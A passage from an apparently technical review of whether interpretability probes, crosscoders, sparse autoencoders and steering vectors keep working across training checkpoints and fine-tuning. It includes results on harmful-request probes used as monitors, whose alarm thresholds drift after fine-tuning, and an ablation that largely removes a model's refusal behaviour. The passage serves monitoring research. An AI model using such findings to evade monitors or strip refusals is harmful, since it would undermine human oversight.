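which gives d = s − λ/(2f), or zero if that is negative. If λ/(2f) is 0.3, a feature with lengths 1.0 and 0.25 at two checkpoints gets lengths 0.7 and 0. It seems to be absent from the checkpoint where it is only weak. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, credit Minder and colleagues with identifying this kind of error, and avoid the penalty by keeping only the largest activations.

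According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026), a crosscoder with a limited number of active features is biased towards using them for common, shared patterns. A small change from fine-tuning contributes little to the reconstruction error, so the crosscoder may fail to represent it even if it greatly changes behaviour. The paper's version reserves some features for the differences between two models and trains them to predict those differences directly.

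Ordinary crosscoders also give each feature a single activation for all checkpoints, so they can't show which checkpoint made it fire. Yu and colleagues solved this when comparing a small model before and after training with feedback from a stronger teacher model. They fed one checkpoint's activations into both of the crosscoder's inputs for the small model, then did the same with the other checkpoint's. After the training, over 98% of the frequently used features fired at rates within 20% of their rates before it.

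A stable firing rate is weaker evidence than a stable firing pattern, because a feature could keep exactly the same rate while responding to different text. On a typical token, about a tenth of the active features changed. In one of the three settings, a feature for the word "Wait" fired 35% less often.

### Reused probes and refitted probes

A reused probe keeps its old weights, while a refitted one learns new weights from labelled examples at the new checkpoint. If only the refitted probe works, the information is still there but its direction has changed.

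Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, call this readout misalignment and distinguish it from a loss of capacity. They define a feature's capacity as

Cᵢ = (φᵢ · φᵢ)² / Σⱼ (φᵢ · φⱼ)²,

where φᵢ is the feature's direction multiplied by its strength, and the sum runs over all features in the layer, including i itself. If French text and quoted speech have directions of equal strength at right angles, each has a capacity of 1. Rotating both by 45 degrees leaves the capacities at 1, so refitting fully repairs the probe. If the two directions merge, each capacity falls to one half, and no linear probe can distinguish French from quotation.

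Reuse has worked well after fine-tuning. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes for harmful requests on four base models. Tsatsos then applied them unchanged to versions fine-tuned on the reasoning of a stronger model:

| Base model | AUC on base model | AUC reused | AUC refitted | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 35° |
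| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35° |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31° |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 31° |

The rotation θ is the angle by which the direction from the average safe request to the average unsafe one changes. If this rotation accounted for all of the probe's loss, the probe would keep cos θ of the separation between the two classes, or 82% at 35 degrees. The reused probes kept 88% to 98%, possibly because part of the rotation lies in directions that the probe ignores.

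The same formula may explain why early pretraining is harder. Ge and colleagues found rotations of nearly 90 degrees around step 1,000, and cos 90° is zero. This is consistent with Stecher and colleagues' finding that reading vectors from step 1,000 failed when put into finished models.

A monitor's alarm threshold can stop working even when its AUC is stable, because AUC stays the same if every score rises by the same amount. At their default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. On the fine-tuned models, the same probes flagged 38–68% of them.

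Tsatsos also compared the probes with a classifier that used only the text of the request. The probes' advantage was 0.15 to 0.20 on the original test set and 0.03 to 0.20 on an independent one. Probes may therefore keep working across versions of a model partly because they detect alarming words, which any version will represent.

Whether a probe still works after fine-tuning also depends on where in the prompt it reads activations. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested probes for whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes fitted to the base models still worked after fine-tuning when they read activations at the text. They transferred only partly at the position where the model produces its answer, although probes fitted to the fine-tuned models worked there.

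The models' own answers often failed to reflect the information that the probes found, which is another reason to finish with an ablation.

There is less evidence on probe reuse during pretraining. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) reports that a probe fitted at step 200,000 of OLMo 3 had an AUC of about 0.75 at the final checkpoint. A probe fitted at step 400,000 of Apertus-8B, about 15% of the way through the checkpoints, reached 0.74. The AUC of another type of probe dropped from 0.67 to 0.56, not much better than guessing. These probes predict how well the model does on benchmarks, so these results don't show that the direction for any particular concept stayed the same.

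Two studies cast doubt on whether a similarity score can replace labelled examples for predicting how well a probe transfers. Tsatsos found no clear relation between rotation and the change in AUC. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) studied transfer between different models and found that better alignment of their activations didn't mean better probe transfer. The probes that transferred best were simple ones that use the difference between two classes' average activations.

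### Old dictionaries and steering vectors

An old SAE can reconstruct a new model's activations well even when its feature labels are out of date. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov et al., 2026) applied SAEs from six base models to their chat versions. Reconstruction was only 7–9% worse, but on tokens where the two models' activations differed most, only 10–50% of the features active in either model were active in both.

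In an analysis of how Gemma-2-2B refuses harmful requests, only five of the 64 features that best distinguished harmful from harmless instructions in the base model were also among the top 64 in the chat model. Removing a direction built from the chat model's features cut the share of safe responses from 100% to about 10%, while removing one built from the base model's features cut it only to about 70%. Different prompt formats could explain some of the mismatch, but someone who had labelled the "harmful request" features before fine-tuning would have missed most of the relevant ones.

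Refitting an SAE doesn't fully solve this. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, trained Pythia-160M for five rounds on text it had generated and compared it with a copy trained equally long on real text. The original SAE did steadily worse on the self-trained model than on the copy. Fine-tuning the SAE removed most of the gap in reconstruction. Probes that used all its features then did about as well as on the copy, but probes that used only the best one or few features still did worse.

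The information survived but spread over more features, as in the two-neuron rotation. In Gemma-2-2B, however, fine-tuning the SAE also largely restored the performance of probes that use only a few features. Training on self-generated text damages a model more than ordinary training does, so these results reflect harsher conditions than a typical update.

A drop in the number of active features can be a sign that an SAE fits a changed model less well. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that an SAE for Gemma 3 1B left 1.1% of the variance unexplained in the full model and 7.7% after magnitude pruning removed half the weights. The average number of active features fell from 11.4 to 4.5. With a different pruning method, that number hardly changed, and the SAE left only 2.4% of the variance unexplained.

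Steering vectors are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) describes vectors that improve performance on maths problems. These vectors usually kept some of their benefit when moved between a base model and its fine-tuned versions. This result concerns fine-tuning, so it is only weak evidence about vectors from early in pretraining.

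### When to reuse, recheck or refit

The safest approach for a probe is to keep a set of labelled examples aside and test both the old probe and a refitted one on them. The results suggest what to do next:

| Old probe | Refitted probe | Likely reason | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | no better | the direction is still good enough | reuse it, but reset the threshold |
| works | clearly better | the direction has partly moved | refit if mistakes are costly |
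| fails | works | the direction has moved but the information remains | refit |
| fails | fails | the information is gone, or has moved to another layer or position | search elsewhere before calling it lost |

Rechecks should be more frequent early in pretraining. In Wilam's study, turnover beyond noise over 1,000 steps fell from 54% at the first checkpoints to 19% at the 4% mark of pretraining. A new training stage or a change in the data or learning rate is also a good reason to recheck, even if few steps have passed.

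The label on a neuron or feature needs its own test, because a good probe score doesn't show what that particular unit responds to. The label can stay if the unit's firing pattern matches the old one about as closely as two measurements of the same checkpoint match each other. If the match is worse, someone should read new examples, including weak activations and inputs that used to activate the unit but no longer do. After an SAE is refitted, every label that matters needs this test, even if reconstruction is as good as before.
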